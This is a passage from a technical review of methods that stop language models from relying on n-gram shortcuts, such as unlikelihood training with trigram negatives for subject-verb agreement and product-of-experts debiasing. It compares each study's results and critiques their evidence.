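Wick and colleagues suspect that the 4-gram model overfitted and produced sentences too similar to the real ones. An unsmoothed model copies the corpus wherever the previous n−1 words have only one continuation. If this happens at a fraction s of positions, the chance of copying 20 words in a row is s²⁰, which is negligible for s = 0.6 but 12% for s = 0.9 and 36% for s = 0.95. Copied negative samples share all their contexts with real text, so training against them mostly flattens the main model's predictions.

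The share s rises with n and falls as the corpus grows. *How much complexity does an RNN architecture need to learn syntax-sensitive dependencies?* (2020) puts the agreement corpus at 1.57 million sentences, of which only 9%, or about 140,000, are for training. At 25 words each, that would be 3.5 million words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples. Most of these never occur in English, but many of the triples that do will appear only once in a corpus this small. A 4-gram model might therefore work well on a much larger corpus, and Wick and colleagues warn against generalising from theirs.

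4-grams may cause another problem besides copying. In "members of parliament are", the subject, the attractor and the verb all fit within four words, so a 4-gram model learns to continue "members of parliament" with "are". Its samples then contain correct agreement, which the main model is trained to unlearn. A trigram model predicts the verb from "of parliament" alone. The problem would persist with a larger corpus, and it could explain why the harm appeared in sentences with one attractor, where such short phrases are most common.

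*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a better-known method, also works best with negatives of intermediate quality. Clark and colleagues hid about 15% of the words in a text, had a small network (the generator) fill the gaps, and trained a larger network to decide whether each word was original or replaced. The larger network learned most when the generator was a quarter to half its size. They speculate that a stronger generator makes the task too hard, or forces the larger network to spend its capacity on modelling the generator. Copying of the original words cannot be the cause here, because they labelled the generator's correct guesses as original.

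The best generator size varies between setups. In *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021), a reimplementation, training collapsed after 10,000 steps when the generator was at least half the size of the main network. *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators* (2022) describes a consensus that the generator should be smaller than the main network, but no consensus on other details.

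### The negative weight in a small network

Wick and colleagues also tested the 200-unit LSTM, which has about 8 million parameters, on the sentence pairs of Marvin and Linzen. The network had trained on the small agreement corpus, so more than two thirds of the pairs contained a word outside its vocabulary. In 24%, the unknown word was the target, the word that differs between the two sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for three sets of pairs.

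| Pairs | α=0 | α=1 | α=2 | α=4 | α=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word known | 72 | 73 | 73 | 65 | 62 |
| Every word known | 72 | 72 | 74 | 56 | 60 |
| All pairs | 65 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

When the network knew the target word, weights of 1 and 2 made almost no difference, and a weight of 8 cost 10 points. Over all pairs, accuracy rose by 2 points instead. The pairs with unknown targets must account for this difference. If they make up 24% of all pairs, accuracy on them nearly doubled:

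$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha=0:&\quad (65-0.76\times 72)/0.24 \approx 43\%\\
\alpha=8:&\quad (67-0.76\times 62)/0.24 \approx 83\%
\end{aligned}$$

Wick and colleagues do not discuss this jump, and its meaning is unclear. If part-of-speech tags replaced the rare words here, as in the training text, then for a pair with two unknown verb forms the network must choose between the tag for a singular verb and the tag for a plural one. The network saw these tags often in training, since Linzen and colleagues report that they make up 9.6% of the tokens in the corpus. If only one form is unknown, the choice is between a very common tag and one particular word, and it may depend on how common each one is. The gain may therefore be a real improvement in agreement between tags, but it is poor evidence about English verbs. The pairs with known targets are better evidence, and a high weight made the results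 on those pairs worse.

The results for pairs in which every word is known are in the same direction but less reliable. At a weight of 8, they do not vary between runs for any construction, which suggests that they come from a single network.

The small network's limited capacity probably explains part of the harm, since its perplexity on real text also worsened at high weights. Wick and colleagues give no results for the 1500-unit LSTM on these pairs, so it is unknown how much better a larger network would have done. The type of sentence may also matter. Trigram negatives had helped the 200-unit network on Wikipedia sentences with attractors, but template sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims" are unlike most of Wikipedia. A network trained strongly to reject odd text might treat them as negatives and stop distinguishing between the verbs.

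### Long and short dependencies

In the farmer sentence, "swims" must agree with "farmer" across the relative clause, and "love" must agree with "parents" inside it. The next table shows the 200-unit LSTM's percent accuracy on these and other constructions.

| Construction | Known targets, α=0 | Known targets, α=2 | Known targets, α=8 | All pairs, α=0 | All pairs, α=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 100 | 84 | 74 | 73 |
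| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 92 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 95 | 95 | 77 | 69 | 72 |
| Across an object relative clause | 76 | 80 | 63 | 65 | 76 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 64 | 64 | 59 | 60 | 55 |
| Simple reflexive pronoun | 84 | 79 | 66 | 79 | 63 |

Over all pairs, a weight of 8 had the expected effect, raising accuracy by 11 points across an object relative clause and lowering it by 5 points inside one. It also lowered accuracy by 16 points on simple reflexives such as "The senators embarrassed themselves", where the noun, the verb and the pronoun form a single trigram. As on Wikipedia sentences without attractors, accuracy fell where trigrams predict well.

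However, the long-distance gain at this weight depends entirely on unknown targets. With known targets, accuracy across an object relative clause fell by 13 points. A weight of 2 raised it by 4 points without hurting agreement inside the clause, but accuracy on reflexives and across a prepositional phrase fell by about as much. For a small network, a low weight gave a modest long-distance gain but lowered accuracy elsewhere, and a high weight hurt both long and short dependencies.

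### A model that had already read a lot of text

Wick and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the agreement corpus for ten passes, with and without trigram negatives. As with the larger LSTMs, the negatives raised perplexity on trigram text and left perplexity on real text about the same. But they hardly changed the model's agreement errors. At four attractors, the error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2% at a weight of 8, a difference of about three of the 546 sentences. At five attractors, it was 3.1% with and without negatives, or five of 161 sentences. With one attractor, it rose from 1.5% to 1.6%.

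The accuracies on Marvin and Linzen's pairs were:

| Construction | Before fine-tuning | α=0 | α=1 | α=8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 89 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 77 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Across an object relative clause | 84 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 94 | 79 | 75 | 77 |
| Simple reflexive pronoun | 98 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| All pairs | 82 | 86 | 85 | 87 |

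Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Wick and colleagues marked a construction as improved if the two models with negatives scored higher on average than both the original GPT-2 and the one with ordinary fine-tuning. By the rounded figures, six of the fifteen constructions qualify, none by more than two points.

The overall score is also a poor measure of performance on short sentences. Marvin and Linzen generated only 280 pairs for simple agreement but 44,800 for each of six other constructions, which together make up about four fifths of the test. The drop from 99% to 94% on simple agreement therefore barely affects the total.

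Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy inside an object relative clause from 94% to 79%, and adding negatives lowered it by only another two to four points. Fine-tuning on the agreement corpus seems to have made GPT-2 worse at this construction, perhaps because the corpus contains few examples of it. Wick and colleagues instead interpret the lower accuracy inside relative clauses as a trade-off between long and short dependencies.

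Negatives helped the large LSTM but not GPT-2, possibly because the LSTM had been trained on less real text. Its training set is about a tenth the size of the test set and contains only about 55 sentences with four attractors and 16 with five. These gave the LSTM little evidence against the shortcut, and negatives may have partly made up for that. GPT-2's web training data had already included many more such sentences. With ordinary fine-tuning, its error rate at five attractors was less than half that of the LSTM trained with negatives. GPT-2 may also have recognised trigram text easily and lowered that text's probability without changing how it handled real sentences.

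If GPT-2 resembles other pretrained transformers, it still had shortcuts to unlearn. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) measures how much more accurate models are on grammar tests when the correct sentence has more common words than the incorrect one, compared with when it has rarer words. The gap was as large as 13.7 points in transformers such as OPT-125M and RoBERTa-base.

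### Three missing comparisons

Wick and colleagues compared training with trigram negatives mainly to training without negatives, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the content of the negatives. A useful control would use shuffled sentences, or text from an unrelated source, as negatives at the same weight. The weaker results with bigrams suggest that the content matters, but a bigram model is not a neutral control because it shares the trigram model's preference for "cabinet is".

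Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, ran such a control for a different method. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose the answer with the largest difference in log probability between the two. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the second version, trained on plausible wrong answers, raised it to 81%. When the wrong answers were text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", accuracy still reached about 70%, so roughly a quarter of the gain from negatives did not require them to be relevant to the question. Their method subtracts one model from another instead of using the unlikelihood loss, so the proportion may differ for the LSTM, but unrelated negatives could well have reduced its errors too.

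Another missing comparison is with other regularisers. The 1500-unit LSTM has 69 million parameters and made 20 passes through about 140,000 sentences, so it could easily have overfitted, and any method that reduces overfitting might have helped. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to words other than the correct one, would be a similar method to test, because trigram negatives also flatten predictions in contexts that they share with real text. In *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024) turned classical n-gram smoothing methods into regularisers for neural networks, and these did as well as label smoothing or sometimes better. A fair comparison would set each regulariser's strength so that perplexity on real text rises by the same amount, and then count agreement errors.

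It is also unknown how far the networks relied on the easy solution of recognising nonsense. GPT-2's high negative perplexity and almost unchanged agreement are what one would expect if it did. One could check by measuring the loss at each position in a trigram sample, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) does for other models. If the main model detects nonsense, its loss should be nearly normal for the first few words and then climb towards that of a uniform guess. A more direct check is to measure whether training with negatives reduces the nearest noun's influence on the choice of verb in real sentences, which contain no nonsense to detect.

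### After 2020

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or trained a larger language model to unlearn samples from an n-gram model of its own corpus. The evidence for the method still comes from one paper, which tested LSTMs of up to 69 million parameters and reported single runs of a 110-million-parameter GPT-2. Wick and colleagues left other transformers and the relation between n-gram length and model quality for future work.

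Later researchers mostly used the unlikelihood loss with negatives they constructed to correct a known fault. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) applies it to translation systems that answer in the wrong language. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) uses it to teach BERT about negation. That paper notes that penalising a word in an arbitrary sentence is problematic because the word may be acceptable there. Trigram samples have the same problem at most positions. The paper's remedy was to pair each negated sentence with one that establishes the facts, and to add a second loss that keeps BERT's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia sentences close to the originals. A similar loss might protect the short dependencies that trigram negatives damaged, at least in a pretrained model whose original predictions are worth keeping.

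*A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (2023) also used an n-gram model as a bad example. This "anti-LM" discourages repetition while a model generates text, with no extra training. Window length mattered there too. Without smoothing, bigrams worked best, because a longer n-gram model could not penalise repeated phrases shorter than its window.

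## 2019 to 2026: Using the simple model's probabilities instead of its samples

An n-gram model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but the unlikelihood loss uses only the sentences the model generates. An alternative approach trains the main model jointly with a fixed simple model, so the main model only has to learn what the simple one misses. Researchers developed this approach in 2019 for classifiers with known shortcuts, and others applied it to language models in 2022, using an n-gram model as the simple model.

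### Training a classifier beside a biased one

In natural-language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair in MNLI, a standard training set, and their habits left shortcuts in it. For example, a "not" in the second sentence suggests contradiction, and many words shared between the two sentences suggest entailment.

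Two groups found the same remedy at about the same time: He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a simple classifier that sees only the shortcut, such as the number of shared words, and then freeze it. If b is its probability for an answer and p is the main model's, the combined probability of answer k is

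$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

This combination is called a product of experts. Training raises the combined probability of the correct answer, but changes only the main model.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and 90% of the training pairs with many shared words are entailments. The simple classifier gives these pairs a 0.9 probability of entailment. If the main model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the combined probability of entailment is also 0.9. Each pair that is an entailment then pushes the main model's logit for entailment up by 0.1, and each pair that is not pushes it down by 0.9. Entailments are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel, and training doesn't teach the main model to associate shared words with entailment. In ordinary training, each push would be 0.5, and the logit would be pushed up by an average of 0.4 per pair.

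Written out for the correct answer y, the loss is

$$-\log\hat p_y=-\log p_y-\log b_y+\log\sum_k p_k\,b_k$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second does not depend on the main model. The third penalises the main model for putting probability where the simple classifier puts it, which is why He and colleagues call this unlearning. Here the penalty is part of the likelihood of the real data, so it needs no negative weight to balance it. The method also uses no generated text, so the main model cannot lower the loss by learning to recognise nonsense.

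After training, both groups discard the simple classifier and use the main model alone. They assume that the shortcut's relation to the answer will change in new data, so the simple classifier's predictions will be unreliable there. Clark and colleagues also give a condition under which discarding it is exactly right. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the answer, and all answers are equally common, the correct prediction is proportional to the product of two predictions, one from the shortcut and one from the rest of the input. The simple classifier supplies the first during training, so the main model learns the second.

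### Scores with and without the shortcut

The usual test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. Half of the pairs are entailments. The rest are not, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a classifier that counts shared words labels them as entailments.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to name the shortcut in advance. Its simple model, TinyBERT, has the same role as a trigram model in unlearning. TinyBERT is a transformer with 4 million parameters, trained on the same examples as the main model, BERT, which has 110 million. The researchers expected such a small network to learn mostly shortcuts. Of the 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, 43% were pairs with a negation that it labeled contradictions, and another 43%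 were pairs with many shared words that it labeled entailments, so it had learned both known shortcuts without being told about them.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. The overall figure for HANS is the average of its two halves.

| Simple model used in training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Shared-word features (Clark and colleagues) | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
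| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| TinyBERT, with the ordinary loss added | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

Each method raised overall accuracy on HANS by about six points and lowered accuracy on MNLI by one to three. Within HANS, the gains and losses were much larger but mostly offset one another. A classifier that had only become less likely to answer "entailment" would show a similar pattern, so these scores are weak evidence that BERT had learned to compare meanings. Similarly, Wick and colleagues' LSTM made fewer errors on sentences with attractors and more on the rest.

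In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a simpler method did slightly better than the product. They weighted each training example by one minus the simple classifier's probability for the correct answer, and the resulting model reached 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI.

He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of non-entailed pairs a classifier finds with the share of its non-entailed predictions that are correct. With hand-made features for shared words and negation, BERT's score on pairs with reordered words rose from 7.8 to 70.9. It rose from 0.4 to 41.2 where the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first, and from 11.9 to 61.0 where it was a complete clause of the first. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

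They raised the score on reordered pairs even more, to 79.8, with a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence and so could not count shared words. This gain is hard to explain by the removal of a known shortcut. Differences between training runs may account for some of it, since Sanh and colleagues found standard deviations of six to eight points on HANS for most of their BERT models. But any change that makes BERT less confident in its usual answers might also produce part of the gain. Without a control, the same could be true of any gain from trigram negatives.

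### When the simple model knows too much

A main model can learn patterns that the simple model misses only if it can represent them. When He and colleagues used a simple model that ignores word order, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 82.1%, while the accuracy of a main model that compares words without regard to order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. Unlearning has the same limit, since a trigram main model would gain nothing from negative samples drawn from a trigram model.

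A simple model that is too strong gives worse results than a weaker one. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a network of 41 million parameters. BERT then got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI, below the third expected from guessing. The larger network was right so often that training on the product of the two models' probabilities left BERT little to learn from except the larger network's mistakes. Negatives from a 4-gram model may have harmed the LSTMs of Wick and colleagues for a related reason, because a better negative model gets more of the language right.

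The product can also make the main model overcorrect. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding two tokens to the second sentence of each pair. The token at the start usually indicated the correct answer, and the token at the end indicated whether the first was reliable. Their simple classifier saw only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the simple classifier's prediction by favoring the other answers. Used alone, it gave the answer indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% an unbiased model would have given.

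They solve this by raising the simple classifier's probabilities to a power that the main model computes for each example. The power fell to zero for examples with unreliable tokens, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for training without the shortcut. The adjustment helped more on a test of questions about pictures, in which the typical answers differ between training and test data. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the plain product and 48.7% with the learned power. An extra penalty that kept the simple classifier's probabilities in use raised accuracy to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so that figure is probably too high.

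### 5-gram probabilities in a language model

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, used the product for next-word prediction. They began from the observation that a 5-gram model does nearly as well as a small GPT-2 on many sentences, and slightly better on the fifth of sentences that it finds easiest. Teaching a neural network what counting can supply seemed a waste. They therefore added the 5-gram model's log probabilities to the network's logits before the softmax. If z is the network's logit for the word w, then

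$$P(w\mid\text{context})\;\propto\;P_{\text{5-gram}}(w\mid\text{last four words})^{\alpha}\;e^{z_w}$$

Here α is the strength of the 5-gram model, not the negative weight, and they tuned it on validation text. The 5-gram model is smoothed, so it never gives a word zero probability. They trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and kept both parts at test time.

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
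|---|---|
| 5-gram model alone | 116.4 |
| GPT-2, 185 million parameters | 22.2 |
| GPT-2 with 5-gram log probabilities | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 averaged with the 5-gram model | 60.2 |
| Adaptive-input transformer, 247 million parameters | 18.9 |
| The same with 5-gram log probabilities | 18.2 |

The product lowered perplexity by about 4% in both networks. Averaging the two models' probabilities made perplexity far worse, but the comparison is not quite fair. If the 5-gram model gets a weight of zero, the average is just GPT-2, which has a perplexity of 22.2, so tuning the weight in the same way as α should have given a perplexity about that low.

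Multiplying still has an advantage over averaging. In the running example, the true probabilities after "the keys to the cabinet" are 0.1 for "are" and 0.001 for "is", and a trigram model gives them 0.003 and 0.06. An equal average of the true probabilities and the trigram model's is about 0.05 for "are" and 0.03 for "is", so "are" is less than twice as probable as "is". However accurate the network is, this average cannot give "is" less than half the trigram model's probability. Multiplying removes that limit, because the network can make its own factor for "is" as small as necessary.

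Li and colleagues also trained on a mixture of five kinds of text: computing, the Koran, law, medicine and film subtitles. They fitted a separate 5-gram model to each kind and used the matching one for each text. Average perplexity was 35.28, compared with 40.86 for GPT-2 alone and 34.44 for copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on each kind separately. They had switched between the same 5-gram models during training, so the experiment does not test a new n-gram model on a finished network, although they present it as adapting a language model without retraining it. The choice of 5-gram model also gave the network information about the kind of text, which GPT-2 alone had to infer from the text itself.

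In translation, reducing α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps gave the best average result, so the finished translator used no n-grams. It averaged 33.97 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on four language pairs, compared with 33.79 when α stayed fixed and 33.32 when the network was trained without n-grams. On a much larger translation corpus, the 5-gram model added only 0.15 BLEU. N-grams seem to help less when the network has more data from which to learn the same statistics.

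### Putting the probability back

The two-word example used earlier for unlearning shows how the two approaches differ. Word A is the next word in 10% of real cases, but the simple model gives it a probability of 0.7. With α = 1, the best the main model can do is to learn the ratio between the true odds and the simple model's odds:

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.7/0.3}\approx 0.048$$

Odds of 0.048 correspond to a probability of about 0.05. The main model by itself therefore underrates A, which compensates for the simple model overrating it. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.0318 for A and 0.2864 for B, and dividing A's product by the sum of the two restores its probability of exactly 0.1.

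Unlearning also moves the main model away from the true probability, to 0.20 at an effective weight of 1, but has no step that moves it back. This matters just as much where the simple model is right. If A has a probability of 0.9 in both real text and the simple model, the main model ends up at 0.5 under either method. The product then returns it to 0.9, but the unlearned model still predicts 0.5.

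If a language model discarded its n-gram part after training, as the classifiers do, it would lose correct local knowledge along with the shortcut. In the running example, the main model's factors are 0.1/0.003 for "are" and 0.001/0.06 for "is". Used alone, it would favor "are" by 2,000 to one instead of 100 to one, which overcorrects in the right direction. But when "the cabinet" is itself the subject and the trigram model already predicts the verb correctly, the main model used alone would give "is" and "are" equal probability. The independence assumption of Clark and colleagues does not hold here, because the words inside an n-gram window are part of the sentence whose grammar the model has to follow.

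Keeping the n-gram model also has a drawback. The combined model's ideal predictions are the true probabilities, as in ordinary training, so the objective favours the agreement rule no more than ordinary training does. If the network has not learned the rule, it gives the two verbs about equal factors, and the combined model follows the n-gram model's preference for "is". Li and colleagues measured perplexity and the quality of translations and summaries, none of which isolates cases like this. Their results support using the product to predict text better on average, but do not show whether it makes attractors less misleading.

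### Subtracting a weaker model during generation

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compare two finished models only while generating text. A large "expert", such as OPT with 13 billion parameters, and a small "amateur", such as OPT with 125 million, both read the text so far. Each candidate token gets the score

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(w)-\log p_{\text{amateur}}(w)$$

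and the program searches for a continuation with a high total. The method builds on the observation that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so tokens that only the large model favours tend to be better.

By itself, the subtraction fails badly. In one example, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it a far lower one, so it had the highest score. The subtraction can also give a correct token a low score. After "unic", both models gave the rest of "unicorn" a probability close to 0.99, so the difference was almost zero. Li, Holtzman and colleagues note that small models also get simple grammar right, including subject-verb agreement, so penalising everything they predict would penalise correct English.

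They therefore consider only tokens that the expert rates at least a tenth as probable as its top choice. This excludes "NetMessage". When the expert is nearly certain, only one candidate remains, so the subtraction has no effect. Without this rule, similarity to human text (MAUVE, where 1 is best) fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Unlearning trigram samples has no such protection for words that both models predict correctly, such as "Kong" after "Hong".

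With the rule in place, human judges rating coherence preferred the result to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. A larger size gap between expert and amateur gave better text, but this did not extend to n-gram models: a trigram amateur gave a MAUVE score of 0.73, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for nucleus sampling in the main experiments. Li, Holtzman and colleagues conclude that subtracting a trigram model's mistakes does not help because a large transformer makes different ones.

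That is a reason for caution about using a trigram model as the negative model for a large transformer. It is not decisive, because the expert's main fault here is repetition. A trigram model fitted to a corpus keeps no record of what has already appeared in the current text, so it cannot identify repeats, but it does share the preference for "is" after "the cabinet".

### N-gram statistics supplied on purpose

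Other researchers treat these statistics as useful knowledge and give them to the network directly. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that neural language models first learn to output each word's overall frequency, whatever the context. Learning this takes hundreds or thousands of training steps, although the frequencies can be computed beforehand. The last layer adds a number called a bias to each word's logit, and this number is the same in every context. Meister and colleagues set the biases to the logarithms of the word frequencies before training. The model's output is then a product of experts in which the simple expert ignores the context.

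Meister and colleagues tested this on translation. Final quality matched or beat that of the usual starting values on five of six data sets, and the model improved faster early in training on five of six. They then removed the bias from the trained models to see what the rest of the network had learned. In an ordinary model, the rest still gave common words higher probabilities. In the model that began with word frequencies, it tended to give them lower ones, which suggests that knowledge of frequency had stayed in the bias and left the rest of the network to model other things. They acknowledge the argument that learning surface statistics harms generalisation, but propose bigram and trigram versions to separate such statistics from the rest of the model's knowledge. Wick and colleagues also aim for this separation, but Meister and colleagues keep the simple statistics in use.

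*The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) supplies longer n-grams as an input to the network. Its method, COUNT, looks up the last few tokens in a table of counts from the training corpus and finds the tokens that most often came next. It averages the network's vectors for those tokens, weighted by frequency, and adds the result to the current token's vector before the first layer. This gives the network a summary of the n-gram prediction, and the network can learn when to rely on it.

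In models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, this lowered the loss on held-out text as much as 46% to 89% more computation would have. The gain on answers to test questions was smaller, equivalent to 6% to 56% more computation. The largest table takes up 797 gigabytes, but it can stay in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than graphics processor memory. The tables can also be replaced. Giving a table of mathematical, biomedical or legal text a quarter of the weight lowered an already trained model's average loss on questions in that field. The 5-gram experiment of 2022 did not include a test on an already trained network.

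Magnusson and colleagues also tried combining n-gram probabilities with the network's predictions at the output. This helped less than giving the network the probabilities as an input, and training the network with the combination worked no better than combining the two after training. That result counts against the idea that a network learns deeper regularities if an n-gram model handles the easy part during training. The advantage may exist only for small corpora like WikiText-103.

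None of this contradicts the agreement results, since most of the scores in these papers are averages, from which we can learn little about sentences with attractors. COUNT might reduce errors with attractors by leaving more of the network free for syntax, or increase them by making the wrong verb's frequency easier for the network to access. Testing agreement in models trained with and without the table would show whether these errors fall or rise.

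### Removing shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for removing shortcuts mostly target one that the researcher can name. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with classifiers that associate a topic with an answer, for example by treating any restaurant review about food as favourable. It trains a small network to transform a text's internal representation until a second classifier can no longer identify the topic. Another network is trained to reconstruct the original representation, which discourages the first from removing everything else. A final component controls how much topic information to keep, since the topic can help if new data resemble the training data.

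Kocak and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of a classifier based on the transformer RoBERTa from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews in which topics no longer predicted the verdict, and from 89.3% to 91.5% on business reviews. Without the reconstruction step, accuracy on business reviews was 79.8%, almost ten points lower than with no treatment. In unlearning, training on positive data plays a similar role to this step. The method relies on topic labels from GPT-4o, although Kocak and colleagues call it unsupervised. They tested it only on sentiment.

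Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the model's input and leave the model unchanged. In one task, a language model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the input ends with the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". They prompt the model once with each possible opinion and average its answers.

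This method is justified by another form of the product of experts. If the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the answer, the model's log odds are the sum of a content term and a shortcut term. Averaging over all values of the shortcut, with fixed weights, gives a score that ranks inputs by content alone. The 2019 methods supplied the shortcut term during training so that the classifier would learn the content term, whereas this method recovers the ranking from a model that has already learned both.

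Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics data in which the user's opinion usually predicted the answer, then tested them on data in which that relation was reversed. They measured how often a model ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. The score rose from 0.062 to 0.725. In a second task, predicting a person's occupation from a biography, gender was the shortcut, and the score rose from 0.271 to 0.930. Without any fine-tuning, the score on the mathematics task was still only 0.113, so the models already had a strong tendency to agree with the user. Averaging raised that score to 0.609.

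The same procedure could in principle correct an agreement error, by averaging a model's predictions after "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". But someone would have to know that the model's shortcut is to match the verb to the nearest noun, find that noun in every sentence and run the model twice. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that having to know the shortcut is a limitation, and suggest combining their method with one that discovers shortcuts. A simple model fitted to the same data, such as TinyBERT or a trigram model, might be a way to discover them.

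## 2022 to 2026: How n-gram statistics enter and leave a model's predictions

In 2020, Wick and colleagues found that larger and longer-trained LSTMs predicted trigram samples better, which they took as growing reliance on n-grams. They described unlearning as a way to keep a model out of local minima, where it overfits the n-grams and further training can't easily improve it. Other researchers have since tracked much larger models through training by testing saved copies, called checkpoints. A 2022 study by Leshem Choshen and colleagues found that neural language models first behave like unigram and bigram models, then diverge from them. (A unigram model uses only word frequencies.) If models stop relying on n-grams on their own, unlearning may be less necessary.

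A model's predictions can correlate with n-gram probabilities without depending on them. After "the key to the cabinet", a bigram model and a model that follows the agreement rule both favour "is". If "cabinet" is changed to "cabinets", a model that relies on the nearby noun will switch to "are". That reliance causes an error only when the noun is an attractor, meaning that it differs in number from the subject. Most of the newer evidence is about correlation.

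### Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints. They built a unigram and a bigram model from counts of single tokens and token pairs in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. They sampled 4,096 sequences of about 2,000 tokens from each model and measured every Pythia checkpoint's loss on them. They did the same with 3-gram and 4-gram models fitted to part of the Pile.

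Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram samples fell steeply to a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. A lower loss means predictions closer to the n-gram model's, so Pythia's predictions moved towards those of the n-gram models, then away, then back. Training runs from different random starting points gave nearly the same curves. On their own samples, the unigram model had a loss of 2.89 bits per byte and the bigram model had a loss of 2.04.

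Belrose and colleagues suggest that the second fall comes from in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a text while processing it. To check this, they measured the loss at each position in the sequences at six checkpoints of the largest model. Early in training, the loss was about the same at every position. Later, it declined through each sequence, so the model was adapting to the unusual text. The timing of this adaptation matches the second fall better for unigram text than for bigram text. Some adaptation to unigram text had appeared by step 1,000, when the second fall begins, but adaptation to bigram text appeared only after step 8,000.

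An ideal reader would adapt in the same way. Suppose it initially gives a text a one-in-a-million chance of having come from a bigram model, and each token favours that explanation over ordinary English by 0.5 nats (invented figures). After 28 tokens, the two explanations are about equally likely, because 28 × 0.5 is about the natural logarithm of a million. From then on, the reader should increasingly predict as a bigram model does, however well it knows English. A model can therefore achieve a low loss on long n-gram samples by adapting to the text rather than by relying on a shortcut.

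The loss never rose on 3-gram or 4-gram samples, although it levelled off for a while on the 3-gram samples. Wick and colleagues also used trigram samples, so their observation that more training lowers the loss on such text has broadly held up. Their LSTMs may also have trained only long enough to show the first part of the curve. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so it had trained on at least 130 million tokens when its loss reached its low point. The LSTMs made fifteen passes through the Penn Treebank's roughly one million words, which is about a tenth of that amount. The comparison is loose because the networks are very different and the LSTMs trained repeatedly on the same text.

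Belrose and colleagues directly tested whether image classifiers rely on pixel statistics. They edited photographs of one class so that the averages and covariances of their pixels matched those of another class, while keeping the object recognisable. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited photographs to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, networks were much less sensitive to these edits. The paper has no equivalent test for language, which would mean changing a sentence's local statistics while keeping its grammar.

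### Matching predictions to rules

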